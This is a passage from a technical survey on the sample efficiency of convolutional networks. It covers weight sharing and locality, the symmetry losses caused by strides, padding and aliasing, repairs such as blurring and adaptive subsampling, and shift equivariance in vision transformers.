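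All three networks have one hidden layer of $k$ units. The CNN applies one filter to every patch, the LCN has a separate filter for each patch, and each unit of the FCN takes the entire image as input. Each unit outputs zero unless the absolute value of its weighted sum exceeds a trainable threshold, which lets the network ignore patches that contain only noise.

A 32×32 colour photograph divides into 64 patches of 4×4 pixels, with 48 numbers in each, so $k = 64$ and $d = 48$ are realistic values. The table omits constants, logarithms and the noise variance, which multiplies every entry. The entries are orders of growth, so they do not predict how large a dataset needs to be.

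| Network | Examples needed | For k = 64 and d = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | at most $k + d$ | 112 |
| LCN | at least $kd$ | 3,072 |
| LCN | at most $k(k + d)$ | 7,168 |
| FCN | at least $k^2 d$ | 196,608 |

The factor of $d$ comes from estimating a signal with $d$ unknown entries from noisy images. The LCN has to repeat this estimation for each patch. It would learn just as well if each patch were rotated differently, so that the signal looked different in every patch, because it has a separate filter to adapt to each version. Its training therefore can't benefit from the signal being the same everywhere. Each filter needs about $d$ images with the signal in its own patch, and only one image in $k$ has the signal there, so the LCN needs about $kd$ images in total.

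The FCN also has to learn where the patches are. Rotating the whole image turns the $k$ possible placements of the signal into $k$ perpendicular directions in a space of $kd$ dimensions. Knowing some of these directions barely narrows down the others, which only have to be perpendicular to them. Estimating each direction takes about $kd$ images that contain it. Only one image in $k$ does, so the FCN needs about $k^2 d$ images in total.

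The CNN avoids both problems, because every image helps train its one filter. It should therefore need about $d$ examples, but the proven bound is $k + d$. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra $k$ to their analysis, which covers only two steps of gradient descent. After the first step, the filter points only slightly towards the signal. The cosine of the angle between them is of order $\sqrt{(k+d)/(kd)}$, or about 0.19 in the example. That is enough for the threshold to screen out most of the noise patches, so the second step can align the filter closely with the signal.

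Because of the extra $k$, the bounds guarantee the CNN an advantage of order 27 over the LCN in the example, although the argument about patches suggests 64. Unlike Wang and Wu's theorems, these results compare the networks under training algorithms with the relevant symmetries, and they show that gradient descent achieves the upper bounds. The task is still easier than recognising an object, because the signal always fills exactly one patch and both networks have the patch boundaries built in.

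### An exact speed-up from sharing

The results so far give upper and lower bounds. Mori and Weber calculate the whole course of training for a CNN and an LCN, and find that, under certain conditions, weight sharing is worth an exact number of examples.

They use a teacher-student model, in which a fixed network (the teacher) produces the labels and other networks (the students) learn to reproduce them. Each input has $P$ positions on a ring, and each position carries $D$ Gaussian numbers, called features. This resembles a late layer of a CNN, with many channels and few positions. The teacher slides one filter around the ring, applies an S-shaped function $g$ to each result and adds everything up:

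$$f(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} g(\lambda_p),$$

where $\lambda_p$ is the filter's output at position $p$. The labels may also contain noise. Both students have the same form as the teacher, except that the LCN has a separate filter at each position.

Training uses each example for a single step of gradient descent, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. When $D$ is very large, random fluctuations average out. A few quantities, such as the overlap between the student's filter and the teacher's, then determine the error and follow exact differential equations. Simulations with $D = 1{,}000$ already agree closely with these equations.

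Suppose first that the positions are uncorrelated and that both students start from matching random weights. If $\varepsilon(n)$ is the error after $n$ examples, then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{LCN}}(Pn) = \varepsilon_{\text{CNN}}(n)$$

throughout training. With four positions, the LCN reaches after 40,000 examples exactly the error that the CNN reached after 10,000.

The CNN learns faster because its filter receives a correction from every position in each example, and these $P$ corrections add up. Each of the LCN's filters receives only the correction from its own position. The corrections also contain random noise, but the features at different positions are nearly perpendicular when $D$ is large and the positions are uncorrelated. The squared size of the combined noise is therefore $P$ times that of a single correction, with no extra contribution from pairs of positions. Since the progress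 and the squared noise grow by the same factor, the CNN follows the LCN's path $P$ times faster.

Raising the LCN's learning rate $P$-fold would not have the same effect as weight sharing, because the noise term grows with the square of the learning rate. Weight sharing acts like adding as many examples as there are shifts.

### The width of the filter

Mori and Weber study locality by giving the CNN student a wider filter than the teacher's. A student whose filter is as wide as the teacher's needs on the order of $D$ examples, while one with a wider filter needs on the order of $D \log D$. They found this by solving the equations numerically, without label noise, and have not proved it.

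The delay is a side effect of shift invariance. Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. The student can match the teacher perfectly by putting the correct weights in any one of its three slots and zeros in the other two, because the sum of the outputs over the whole ring is the same whichever slot it uses. Early in training, the filter moves partly towards all of these solutions. It then reaches a plateau where the error stops falling and the filter has the same overlap with the teacher whether read forwards or backwards.

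To leave the plateau, the student must settle on one of the possible solutions. The random starting weights favour one direction by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{D}$, and this imbalance grows exponentially with $n/D$. It becomes large when $n/D$ is of order $\log D$, so the total $n$ is of order $D \log D$. A filter of the right width has only one solution, so it does not need this step.

This penalty is mild, because increasing the number of features from a thousand to a million only doubles $\log D$. In this model, weight sharing therefore matters much more than locality.

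### Correlated positions

Mori and Weber imitate the correlations in photographs by giving the features at every pair of positions a correlation $c$. With $c = 0.5$, four positions and the same learning rate for both students, the exact relation no longer holds, and the LCN learns faster than the CNN even with equal numbers of examples.

Correlation also affects the error that remains after long training. With noisy labels and a constant learning rate, every new example pushes the weights slightly away from the right values, so the error settles at a level above zero, called the noise floor. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the LCN's floor is

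$$F_{\text{LCN}} = \frac{P\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+2T}},$$

where $T$ measures the size of the teacher's weights. The CNN's floor is a multiple of it:

$$F_{\text{CNN}} = F_{\text{LCN}}\left(1 + (P-1)\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{1+2T}{(1+T)^2 - c^2T^2}}\right).$$

Without correlation, the multiple is 1 and the floors are equal. The width of the filter affects neither of them.

For $P = 4$, $T = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, the square root is $\sqrt{3/3.75} = 0.894$ and the multiple is $1 + 3 \times 0.5 \times 0.894 = 2.34$. The CNN's floor is about 2.3 times as high as the LCN's.

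The difference comes from how errors at different positions combine. Near the end of training, the filter outputs of both students have errors of the same typical size. The LCN's filters have independent errors, which partly cancel in the sum. The CNN applies one slightly wrong filter to four similar inputs, so it makes a similar error each time. For a plain sum of four errors with correlation 0.5, the variance would be $4 + 12 \times 0.5 = 10$, compared with 4 for independent errors. The S-shaped function lowers this ratio from 2.5 to 2.3. The ratio grows with the number of positions and would be about 29 for 64 positions. The effect would probably be smaller for real photographs, because the correlation between pixels weakens with distance, whereas every pair has the same correlation in the model.

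A fair comparison should also give each network its own best learning rate. Mori and Weber therefore choose, for each length of training, the constant rate that gives each student the lowest final error. The LCN then has the lower error after short training, and the CNN has the lower error after long training. The CNN's best rate is lower than the LCN's whenever the positions are correlated. The CNN can use a lower rate because it approaches the teacher faster at small learning rates. Since the noise floor is proportional to the rate, the lower rate makes up for the CNN's larger floor at any given rate.

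The crossover comes early. Their approximate formula puts it at a correlation of about $0.24\,n/D$ in their main example, which has four positions and a filter one position wide. For $c = 0.5$, the CNN becomes the better model after roughly $2D$ examples, or two for each of its $D$ weights. They found the same kind of crossover when they doubled the number of positions, the filter width, the size of the teacher's weights or the noise level.

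Correlation therefore weakens the case for weight sharing mainly when training is short or the learning rate is badly chosen. Its effect is less clear when a network trains repeatedly on a small dataset, because the equations assume a fresh example at every step. They leave out memorisation of the training set, which is a central problem when data is scarce.

### When locality determines the learning rate

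Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion about which constraint matters more. They study kernel regression. Their target is a sum over windows of the input,

$$f(x) = \sum_i g(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the content of window $i$ and $g$ is a random function with a chosen degree of smoothness $\alpha$. The students are kernels derived from very wide CNNs and LCNs with one hidden layer and filters of width $s$.

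As long as the student's filter is at least as wide as the target's windows, and the target is not too smooth for the kernel, the test error after $n$ examples shrinks as

$$\varepsilon \sim n^{-\alpha/s}.$$

The exponent does not depend on the input size and is the same for the CNN and the LCN. Without weight sharing, the formula becomes $(n/N)^{-\alpha/s}$, where $N$ is the number of windows, so the LCN needs $N$ times as many examples as the CNN to reach the same error.

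Favero and colleagues tested this on inputs of nine numbers with $\alpha = 1$. With filters of width 3, the error should shrink as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it should take $2^3 = 8$ times as many examples. With filters as wide as the input, halving it should take $2^9 = 512$ times as many, even with weight sharing. An LCN should need 9 times as many examples as a CNN to reach the same error, however low that error is. The measured errors followed these predictions even with only a few hundred examples. On CIFAR-10 photographs, local kernels with smaller filters also improved faster as the dataset grew.

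One paper concludes that a CNN's performance comes mainly from locality rather than weight sharing. Its main derivation uses statistical physics methods that are not fully rigorous, but it also proves a related result under an extra assumption about the kernel.

The two teacher-student models differ in how much there is to learn within a window. Mori and Weber's teacher computes one weighted sum and passes it through a known function, so tripling the width of the student's filter only triples the number of unknown weights. Favero and colleagues allow $g$ to be almost any function of a given smoothness. Recording such a function at ten values of each variable takes 1,000 entries for three variables and a billion for nine, so a narrow window helps much more in their model.

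The students differ too. The exponent in Favero and colleagues' formula depends on the width of the student's filter, even when the target's windows are narrower, because a fixed kernel can't learn to ignore irrelevant inputs. Mori and Weber's student does learn this, by shrinking the unneeded weights to zero, so an overly wide filter adds only the logarithmic penalty. Practical CNNs also learn their filters, but the function they have to learn within a window is surely more complicated than one weighted sum.

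In Favero and colleagues' model, weight sharing does not change the exponent, which describes how fast the error shrinks as the dataset grows, but it does reduce the number of images needed by a factor of $N$, the number of windows in an image. If a 32×32 image has a window around every pixel, $N$ is 1,024, and an LCN would need about five million images to match a CNN trained on 5,000. For someone who has only 5,000 images, that fixed factor could matter more than the exponent.

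### Patterns that stay in one place

Weight sharing can pool information about a pattern only if the pattern occurs in more than one place. In *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) study labels that depend on $k$ consecutive bits at one fixed place in a string of $n$ bits. They prove that gradient descent can train a CNN of manageable size on this task when $k$ is about $\log n$. Their CNN has separate output weights for each position, which let it select the right place. The key step of the proof does not use weight sharing, so the same result holds for a locally connected network (LCN). They call LCNs "as good as" CNNs for this problem.

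An FCN of manageable size fails. One hard case is the parity of the $k$ bits, which is whether the number of −1s among them is even or odd. The distribution of the FCN's random starting weights doesn't depend on the order of the bits, so finding the parity of $k$ neighbouring bits is as hard as finding the parity of any $k$ bits. With 100 bits and $k = 7$, there are about 16 billion possible sets of 7 bits. The average squared gradient at the start of training is at most proportional to one over roughly that number, so it gives gradient descent almost no information. This computational result shows that training gets stuck, but it doesn't establish a minimum number of examples for the FCN.

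Malach and Shalev-Shwartz ran a similar test with rows of handwritten digits, labelled by the parity of the middle three. The CNN and LCN had filters wide enough to cover three digits. Both did well at every row length tested, while the FCN's accuracy fell to chance with 19 digits. The LCN clearly outperformed the CNN. The paper doesn't explain this difference, but a likely reason is that only the filters over the middle digits matter. An LCN can fit those filters to the task alone, while a CNN has to apply the same filters to the irrelevant digits too.

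When the label instead depended on the first, middle and last digits, the FCN did much better than both local networks on short rows, and all three did poorly on long ones. Locality hurt the CNN and LCN because, with only one hidden layer, none of their units received input from all three digits.

Depth can remove this handicap. Wang and Wu prove that a CNN whose layers each halve the input's length can pick out any small set of positions, however far apart, and learn a suitably regular function of them from about $\log^2 d$ examples. Each layer has a filter of width 2 and can keep either the left or the right member of each pair, so some sequence of these choices reaches any given position. In an experiment with 4,096 inputs and 400 training examples, a six-layer CNN learned targets that depended on distant inputs and targets that depended on nearby ones. A two-layer FCN fitted the training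 examples but failed on new ones.

### Features that move at several scales

Objects in photographs have parts, which have parts of their own, and these can all shift slightly relative to one another. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, built an artificial dataset with this structure. A class label generates $s$ features, each feature generates $s$ smaller ones, and so on for $L$ levels. At each level, a feature occupies one of $s_0 + 1$ slots at random, leaving the rest blank. Every feature can also appear in $m$ interchangeable forms.

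They trained deep CNNs and LCNs whose windows matched this hierarchy, and recorded how many examples each needed to reach a 10% error. For $n_c$ classes, the measurements fitted

$$n_{\text{LCN}} \sim s^{L/2}\,(s_0+1)^L\, n_c\, m^L, \qquad n_{\text{CNN}} \sim (s_0+1)^2\, n_c\, m^L,$$

apart from constants. With $s = 2$, $s_0 = 1$ and three levels, the LCN's expression is about six times the CNN's. Each further level multiplies the ratio by about 2.8, so the advantage of sharing grows with the depth of the hierarchy.

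The LCN needs so many training images mainly because of blank slots. Each weight in its first layer is connected to one fixed input position, which contains a feature in only one image out of $(s_0+1)^L$, or one in eight in this example. The other seven provide no information about that weight. A shared weight is applied at many positions in each image, so it encounters features far more often.

The parameter $s_0$ controls how far features can move, which is a main difference between Malach and Shalev-Shwartz's task and that of Lahoti and colleagues. If $s_0$ is zero, features cannot move. Tomasini and Wyart cite earlier experiments on that version of the data, in which architecture made little difference to how many examples a sufficiently deep network needed, even if it was fully connected. If features can move, both the LCN and the CNN need more examples, but the LCN's increase compounds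 at every level. Tomasini and Wyart have not yet explained why the number of examples the CNN needs grows with the square of $s_0 + 1$.

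## How strides, borders and aliasing break the symmetry in real convolutional networks

The proofs so far apply to convolutions that compute an output at every position and wrap around at the edges. Most CNNs used in practice instead skip positions to save computation and fill the space beyond the image border with zeros. Both choices weaken the shift symmetry, so they may also reduce how much training data the symmetry saves.

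### Skipped positions

A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second output. This reduces the computation in later layers and lets each of their units depend on a larger part of the image. Take the signal $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ and keep the first, third and fifth values. The result is $(0, 0, 0)$. If we first shift the signal one place to the right, the result is $(0, 1, 0)$. No shift turns $(0, 0, 0)$ into $(0, 1, 0)$, so the layer is not equivariant. Global average pooling does not remove the difference, because the two means are 0 and 1/3.

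A layer with a stride of 2 is still equivariant to even shifts, because it keeps the same values as it would without the shift. A second such layer reduces these shifts to multiples of 4, a third to multiples of 8, and so on. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, has five such layers, for a total stride of $2^5 = 32$. It is therefore exactly equivariant only to shifts that are multiples of 32 both horizontally and vertically, which is one whole-pixel shift in $32^2 = 1{,}024$. For a 224×224 image with wrap-around edges, that is 49 of the 50,176 possible shifts.

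*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) confirmed this pattern in VGG, another common CNN. Every layer before the first subsampling step was exactly equivariant. Later layers were exactly equivariant only for certain shifts, and each further subsampling step doubled the spacing between those shifts.

### Aliasing

The lost 1 is an example of aliasing, which is easiest to see by writing a row of pixels as a sum of waves with different numbers of cycles. Shifting the row by a fraction $b$ of its length multiplies the component with $n$ cycles by $e^{-2\pi i n b}$, so its phase changes in proportion to its frequency.

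Suppose a row of 16 pixels contains a wave with six cycles. A stride of 2 leaves eight samples, which can only represent waves of up to four cycles. At those eight points, the six-cycle wave has the values $(1, 0, -1, 0, 1, 0, -1, 0)$, the same as a two-cycle wave running in the opposite direction, with frequency −2.

Now shift the row by one pixel, so that $b = 1/16$. The true frequency of 6 gives a phase change of −135°, but the false frequency of −2 gives +45°. These are half a cycle apart, so the results have opposite signs:

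- Shifting and then subsampling gives $(-0.71, -0.71, 0.71, 0.71, \dots)$.
- Subsampling and then shifting gives $(0.71, 0.71, -0.71, -0.71, \dots)$.

Gruver and colleagues describe this as a translation by the wrong amount. Here the component moves by −2/6 of the intended distance, a third as far and in the opposite direction.

Aliasing can also change the mean of a feature map. A pattern that alternates between +1 and −1 has a mean of zero, but subsampling by a factor of two turns it into a constant +1 or −1, depending on which positions the layer keeps.

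### Nonlinear layers and fractional shifts

Setting negative numbers to zero also causes aliasing, even without a stride. This operation commutes with shifts by whole steps, but not with shifts by half a step. It turns $(1, 0, -1, 0)$ into $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, with a mean of 0.25. The same wave shifted by half a step is $(0.71, 0.71, -0.71, -0.71)$, which becomes $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$, with a mean of 0.35. Cutting off the negative half of a wave creates sharp corners, which contain frequencies too high for the grid to represent.

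This matters even if the image moves only by whole pixels. After a total stride of 32, a one-pixel shift in the image is 1/32 of a step in the last feature map, so most whole-pixel shifts are fractional shifts for the deeper layers.

Gruver and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs to measure how much each layer of a trained network contributed to its equivariance error. In all the CNNs, much of the error came from subsampling and nonlinearities. In ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for translation, which suggests that aliasing is the main cause in each case.

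### Borders and final layers

A CNN can also lose the symmetry at the edges of the image. Suppose a filter replaces each number with its right-hand neighbour, which moves everything one place to the left. With zeros beyond the border, $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)$ becomes $(0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$, but $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ becomes $(0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ because the 1 moves past the edge. The largest output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it depends on where the 1 was. Ten such layers would erase anything within ten pixels of the left border.

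Kayhan and van Gemert showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) that training finds filters of this kind. They placed the same image patch in the top left or bottom right corner and trained a network to tell the two cases apart. One layer with a single 5×5 filter, followed by taking the maximum over all positions, did this with perfect accuracy. Deeper networks can do it far from the border. An 18-layer ResNet still succeeded when a black margin 128 pixels wide surrounded the picture, which is wider than the distance from any pixel of a 224×224 image to its nearest edge (at most 112 pixels).

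Convolutional networks can encode position without being trained to. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then trained one small convolutional layer to predict each pixel's horizontal coordinate from the networks' features. On natural images, the rank correlation between the predicted and true coordinates was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for the 152-layer ResNet, compared with 0.01 when the small layer received the raw image instead. On blank white images, which contain no clues to position, the correlations were higher, at 0.87 and 0.99.

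A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), reports that the predictions became much worse when VGG16 had no zero padding, and that zero padding encodes more position information than other common types of padding. Global pooling does not remove this information. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), CNNs encode position in the pattern of values across channels, which remains after averaging over positions.

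Kayhan and van Gemert also tested whether a network would rely on position when the task did not require it. Each image had a red and a green block, and the label depended only on which was on the left. In the 2,000 training images, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. They then tested a four-layer network on images with the same arrangement and on images with the two heights swapped:

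| Treatment of the border | Heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution adds enough zeros around the image for every filter weight to meet every pixel, so the output is slightly larger than the input. The usual padding discards some of these outputs near the border, which reveals position to the network, and with it the network learned mostly the height of the blocks instead of their order. Full convolution prevents this by keeping those outputs. Wrap-around padding also prevents it, but places pixels from opposite edges side by side, which probably explains its lower accuracy.

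Older designs such as VGG also lose the symmetry at the end, because they flatten the last feature maps into a list and apply a fully connected layer. If a map contains $(3, 0)$ and the weights are 1 and −1, the output is 3. After a shift by one place, the map contains $(0, 3)$ and the output is −3. This would happen even if every earlier layer were perfectly equivariant. ResNet and many later networks use global average pooling instead.

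### Predictions that change after one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018) made the first systematic measurements in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* They tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, moving each photograph by one pixel, a change people could not see. With ordinary crops, the predicted class changed for 5% to 14% of images in VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on a larger black background, the figure reached nearly 30% for some networks.

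The networks had been trained on random crops, so their training data already included shifted images. Azulay and Weiss found that this made them invariant mainly on images resembling the training set. Shifting almost never changed the predicted class for the most typical photographs, but it changed the class almost 30% of the time for the least typical ones.

When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on features from different layers, a one-pixel shift changed fewer than 5% of predictions for early layers and a larger share for deeper ones. A small CNN without any subsampling was perfectly invariant on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as the same design with subsampling. Removing every stride requires too much computation for large images, so most repairs change how the network subsamples.

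### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy for aliasing in signal processing is to remove high frequencies before discarding samples. Zhang worked out where to do this in a CNN. Max pooling takes the largest value in each small window. With windows of two and a stride of 2, it turns the signal $(0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1)$ into $(0, 1, 0, 1)$. Shifting the signal by one place changes the output to $(1, 1, 1, 1)$.

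Zhang splits this operation into two steps and inserts a blur between them:

1. Take the maximum of each neighbouring pair at every position, which gives $(0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1)$.
2. Blur the result with the fixed weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives $(0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75)$.
3. Keep every second value.

The output is now $(0.5, 1, 0.5, 1)$ for the original signal and $(0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75)$ for the shifted one. These still differ, but they have the same mean, whereas the means without the blur were 0.5 and 1. For a strided convolution, the network computes the convolution at every position, applies the nonlinearity, blurs and then subsamples.

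Zhang measured consistency, the percentage of cases in which a network gives two shifted versions of an image the same label. For a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 without shifted copies of the images, a seven-pixel blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and accuracy on unshifted images from 91.6% to 93.0%. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a five-pixel blur raised consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. When Zhang let training adjust the blur weights, consistency was slightly worse than with fixed weights. Training rewards correct labels but does not directly reward keeping the symmetry.

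Blurring cannot guarantee invariance, because the next nonlinearity can undo its effect. Azulay and Weiss give an example in which a single spike, after blurring and subsampling, becomes $(0, 4, 4, 0)$ at one position and $(1, 6, 1, 0)$ at the next. Both sum to 8, but a unit that outputs zero for anything below 5 responds only to the second. In their tests, networks with blurring still changed their prediction about 15% of the time when a small photograph on a black background moved by one pixel.

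### Choosing the grid from the signal

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, leave the signal sharp and change which samples the layer keeps. A layer with a stride of 2 can subsample a row in two ways and an image in four, depending on the starting position. Ordinary layers always start at the same position. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes all four candidates, sums the squared values in each across all channels, and keeps the one with the largest total.

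Shifting the input only reorders the candidates and may shift their contents, so the layer selects the same values. For $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$ the candidates are $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$, and the layer keeps the second. After a shift by one place they are $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0)$, and it keeps the first. Both outputs contain the 1 and are exact shifts of each other, so later nonlinearities cannot make them diverge, and global average pooling gives identical results. This fails only when two candidates tie, which affected at most 10 of 50,000 ImageNet images.

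Chaman and Dokmanić compared the methods in 18-layer ResNets, with wrap-around padding, wrap-around shifts and no shifted images in training:

| Subsampling method | CIFAR-10 consistency | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet consistency | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 92.0% | 80.4% | 64.9% |
| Five-pixel blur | 98.2% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 66.9% |
| Adaptive grid | 100% | 94.0% | 100% | 67.1% |
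| Adaptive grid and blur | 100% | 94.5% | 99.98% | 67.5% |

The adaptive networks were perfectly consistent even before training, so the symmetry comes from the architecture. It also holds for unfamiliar images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 test images upside down, consistency stayed at 100% with adaptive grids but fell to 89.2% with the blur and to 84.9% for an ordinary network trained on shifted images.

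The guarantee depends on wrap-around edges. With ordinary zero padding and shifted crops, the adaptive grid raised consistency on CIFAR-10 only from 90.8% to 95.1%. The grid also makes the network slower, taking about 12 milliseconds per image instead of 8.

Recent work has extended both blurring and the adaptive grid. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes blurring as a good approximation to shift invariance and discusses a variant of the adaptive grid in which a small CNN learns which candidate to keep. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) replaces local blurring with an exact cut-off that deletes every frequency the smaller grid can't represent.

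*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) describes a feature map as a sum of smooth patterns centred on its largest value. This centre moves with the image, so the patterns' coefficients do not change. The paper's networks reached 100% consistency on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and rotated handwritten digits, but the proof covers only wrap-around shifts by whole pixels.

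Fractional shifts remain harder to handle than whole-pixel shifts. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) found that transformers with adaptive grids had 100% consistency for whole-pixel shifts but only 87.5% to 94% for half-pixel shifts, while those with layers designed to prevent aliasing stayed near 99% for both.

### Whether the repairs help with small datasets

If shift symmetry reduces the need for training data, a CNN with better symmetry should have a larger advantage on smaller datasets. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this by comparing the usual zero padding with full convolution. They trained a ResNet-50 with each, using the same random seed, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 50, 100, 250 or 500 images per class, and then on the complete dataset.

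With 50 images per class, accuracy rose from 26.4% to 31.1%. The gap narrowed with more images, and with large amounts of data the two versions performed about equally well. The same trend appeared in a second task, deciding whether two small image patches show the same point of a scene. With little training data, full convolution cut the false positive rate from 0.145 to 0.083. This is a 43% reduction, although the paper calls it a 75% improvement.

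They also trained networks from scratch to recognise human actions in two small video collections, UCF101 with about 13,000 clips and HMDB51 with about 7,000:

| Network | UCF101, usual padding | UCF101, full convolution | HMDB51, usual padding | HMDB51, full convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 38.6% | 40.6% | 16.1% | 19.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 37.0% | 46.9% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 44.1% | 14.3% | 19.0% |

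Full convolution did better in all six comparisons. It also reduced overfitting. For ResNet-18 on HMDB51, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 35.7 to 25.7 percentage points.

These results support the usual explanation of why CNNs need few examples, but they test only a small part of it. Both versions of the network share weights across positions, so the comparison measures the effect of removing one flaw in a symmetry the network already mostly has. Both also keep their strides, so neither is fully equivariant. Besides improving the symmetry, full convolution enlarges the feature maps and made ResNet-50 15% slower to train, and the extra computation near the borders might account for some of the gain. The paper doesn't report how much the ImageNet and video results vary between repeated runs, and the gains on UCF101 range from 2 to 10 points, so their exact size is uncertain.

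The evidence on strides is less direct, because Zhang, like Chaman and Dokmanić, trained on full datasets. Their repairs improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 when training included no shifted images, but the advantage mostly disappeared when it did. With the adaptive grid and a three-pixel blur, Chaman and Dokmanić's ResNet-18 scored 94.6% against 94.3% for the ordinary version, while their ResNet-50 scored 94.4% against 94.8%. The repaired networks were still more consistent, at 100% compared with about 98%. On a dataset of this size, training on shifted copies apparently provides most of the accuracy that built-in symmetry would add.

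Removing position information can also do harm when labels depend on position, as with the sky at the top of a landscape. Kayhan and van Gemert say a network should use location in such cases. Bruintjes (2026), in *Learning with Spatial Biases in Vision Models*, likewise finds that learning position helps with some data but not others, and argues for architectures that can adjust how much they rely on position.

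## How self-attention responds to shifted images

Self-attention, the central operation of a transformer, is equivariant to shifts of the items it processes. But vision transformers lose this symmetry because they cut the image into patches on a fixed grid and usually add information about each patch's position.

### From patches to a prediction

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224×224 photograph yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each containing 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix, which turns it into a token, a list of $D$ numbers. In the standard design that Michaeli and Soudry describe, the network also places an extra class token at the front and adds a positional encoding to each token. The last layer computes the label from the class token.

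The tokens then pass through a series of blocks. Each block contains self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately.

For self-attention, write the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. Three learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value for each token:

$$Q = XW_q, \qquad K = XW_k, \qquad V = XW_v.$$

The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ give a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query. An operation called softmax converts the scores of token $i$ into positive weights that add up to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of all the values:

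$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

In matrix form, $A(X) = \operatorname{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$.

Suppose four tokens hold one number each, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. The first token has a score of 1 with itself and 0 with the others, so its output is $e/(e+3) \approx 0.48$. Each of the other tokens has a score of 0 with every token, so it outputs the average of all four. The result is $(0.48, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$.

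A real layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and one more matrix combines their results. The small network that follows widens each token from $D$ numbers to $4D$, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it back to $D$. Each block also rescales the tokens before both steps, which is called layer normalisation. It then adds the output of each step to that step's input.

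A transformer therefore does share weights, since every token passes through the same matrices. In one respect it shares more than a CNN. *Translution* (2025) points out that a convolutional filter has separate weights for each offset from its centre, while attention uses the same three matrices for every offset. With $D$ numbers per token, a 3×3 convolution has $9D^2$ weights. The query, key and value matrices have $3D^2$ in total, even though each token can draw on the whole image.

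In the earlier table of layer types, attention belongs with the layers that take the whole image as input and share weights. Standard ViTs lack locality and don't handle position in a way that preserves translation equivariance.

### Symmetry under every reordering

Suppose we reorder the tokens with a permutation matrix $P$, so that $X$ becomes $PX$. The learned matrices multiply from the right, so the queries, keys and values become $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. If $S$ is the matrix of scores, the new scores are $PSP^\top$, with rows and columns reordered in the same way. Softmax treats each row separately and does not depend on the order of the entries within it. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity,

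$$A(PX) = P \operatorname{softmax}(S)\, P^\top P V = P\,A(X).$$

Reordering the tokens just reorders the outputs. In the example, moving the 1 to the second place gives $(0.25, 0.48, 0.25, 0.25)$. The other steps in a block process each token separately, so they have the same property. Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) start from this property in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* and then look for the parts of a ViT that break it.

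Self-attention is equivariant to every reordering of its tokens, including cyclic shifts. With 196 tokens, only 196 of the more than $10^{365}$ possible orders are cyclic shifts. A ViT without positional encodings would assign the same label to a photograph and to the same patches in random order. It could still use the arrangement of pixels inside each patch, but not the fact that the eyes are above the mouth. Most image labels have far less symmetry than this.

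### Absolute and relative encodings

Absolute encodings provide information about position by adding a matrix $E$, with a different row for each position, to the input $X$. After a shift $T$, the network processes $TX + E$, but equivariance would require $T(X + E) = TX + TE$. The two are equal for every shift only if all the rows of $E$ are identical, in which case $E$ contains no information about position.

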